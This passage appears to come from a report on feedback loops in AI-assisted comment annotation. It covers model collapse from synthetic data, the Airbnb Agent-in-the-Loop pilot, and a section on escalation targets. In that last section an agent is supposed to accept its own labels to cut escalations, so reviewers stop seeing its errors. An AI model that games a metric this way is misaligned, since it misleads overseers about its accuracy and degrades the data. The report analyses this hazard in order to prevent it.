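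Model collapse is a more extreme version of this loop. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as the decline of generative models, which produce text or images, as developers train each generation on more output from earlier ones. The review says that even a small proportion of this synthetic data can cause collapse, after which recovery is nearly impossible. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data.

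It also cites the main opposing result, that drift stays within a limit if developers keep the original human data and add synthetic data to it. *Position* (2025) argues that the results differ largely because the studies treat old data differently. Errors grow without limit in studies that replace the old data each time, but not in studies that let real and synthetic data accumulate. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derived a threshold for the ratio of human to synthetic data, above which training stays stable.

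The two sides are partly answering different questions. A model's decline can be limited and still leave it worse than a model trained only on human data. Keeping human data seems to prevent decline without limit, but synthetic data can still do harm.

A simple calculation shows the difference for labels. Assume that each new model copies the error rate of its training labels and adds 1 percentage point of its own, and that a share *h* of the training labels comes from people who are always right:

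next error rate = (1 − *h*) × current error rate + 1 point

With no human labels, the error rate grows from 1% to 11% after ten rounds of retraining and keeps rising. When humans provide 20% of the labels, it reaches 4.6% after ten rounds and levels off at no more than 5%, which is still far above the starting rate.

Annotation is safer than text generation in one respect, because people still write the comments and only the labels are synthetic. Training can average out random mistakes, but not a mistake that the agent makes every time, and human labels offer no protection if the reviewers copied them from the agent. The forum should keep a permanent store of labels that people chose without seeing the agent's, include it in every round of training, and make sure it covers the kinds of comments that the agent no longer escalates.

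### A fast feedback loop at Airbnb

Retraining more often helps an agent keep up with new data, but it also passes on mistakes faster. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a system at Airbnb that tries to do the first without the second. (The "agents" in the title are human support staff.) When a customer writes in, one model finds relevant documents and another drafts two replies. The staff member gives four kinds of feedback while handling the case:

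- which reply is better, and by how much
- whether they would use it, and why
- whether the documents were relevant
- what information was missing

An LLM and a sample of human reviewers then check whether the feedback matches what the staff member did. It wouldn't match if, for example, someone marked a policy as irrelevant and then quoted it to the customer. Another automatic filter removes doubtful examples, including about a third of those meant for the model that writes replies. The rest go into the next round of training.

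In the pilot, 40 staff members annotated more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day each, without falling behind colleagues who annotated none. An update had taken three months when the company collected its labels separately from customer service, and the new process cut that to weeks.

| Measure | Before | Trained on separately collected labels | Trained on live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
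| Top 8 documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with documents that people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correct replies | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |

The separately collected labels had already produced 40% to 70% of each gain, so the live feedback accounts for only part of the headline figures. The test cases also came from the live system, which favours models trained on data from the same source. The greater benefit may be the shorter wait for an update.

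Most of the feedback didn't have to be immediate. In a comparison on about 2,000 cases, staff gave feedback either during the conversation or afterwards. Timing made no real difference to their judgments of the replies and documents. For missing information, agreement with the checkers was 76.5% during the conversation but only 63.9% afterwards, presumably because people forget what they had to look up. Zhao and colleagues recommend collecting feedback on missing information immediately and the rest later. The forum's reviewers could report a missing rule as soon as they notice it and write up their reasons at the end of the shift.

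Retraining on a mix of old and new examples improved the choice of the top eight documents by 8% on old cases and 4% on recent ones, compared with training on new examples alone. Staff saw the model's replies before judging them, which may have influenced their feedback. The pilot shows that a fast loop can work, but Zhao and colleagues admit that it was too short to show how annotation would change over time, so it doesn't establish whether such a loop stays accurate for years.

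### Targets that reward silence

The other loop starts when a manager wants fewer escalations. The escalation rate is easy to count and should fall as the agent improves, but it also falls if the agent just reports higher confidence. Zhang, Wang and Chen cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

In the earlier audit example, the agent escalated 1,000 of 10,000 comments, and reviewers corrected 300 of those labels. Another 450 errors remained among the accepted labels. Suppose the manager asks for half as many escalations, and the agent accepts its own labels for 500 of the 1,000 comments without improving them. If those 500 are typical, 150 more errors enter the dataset, raising the total to 600.

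The team's figures would look excellent, with half as many escalations and 150 corrections instead of 300. But corrections have fallen because reviewers no longer see the other mistakes. If the team revises its prompts automatically and keeps whichever version escalates least, it will select for overconfidence in every round. The agent will then have fewer corrections to learn from, and its labels are likely to get worse.

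The Airbnb pilot had a milder case of the same problem. When the developers trained the model only on replies that staff clearly preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the overlap with the documents that people cited fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they then also required that staff had used the reply, the overlap rose to 0.137 and helpfulness fell to 0.718, still above the starting point.

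The forum can avoid the trap by setting a target for total cost instead, with errors estimated from random audits. If a review costs $1 and an error costs $10, the original arrangement costs $1,000 + $4,500 = $5,500. After the cut it costs $500 + $6,000 = $6,500, which is $1,000 more. If the agent had really improved and only 25 of the 500 newly accepted labels were wrong, the total would be $5,250, a saving of $250. Someone who isn't responsible for meeting the target should draw the audit sample, because otherwise the easiest way to lower the error estimate is to check fewer labels.
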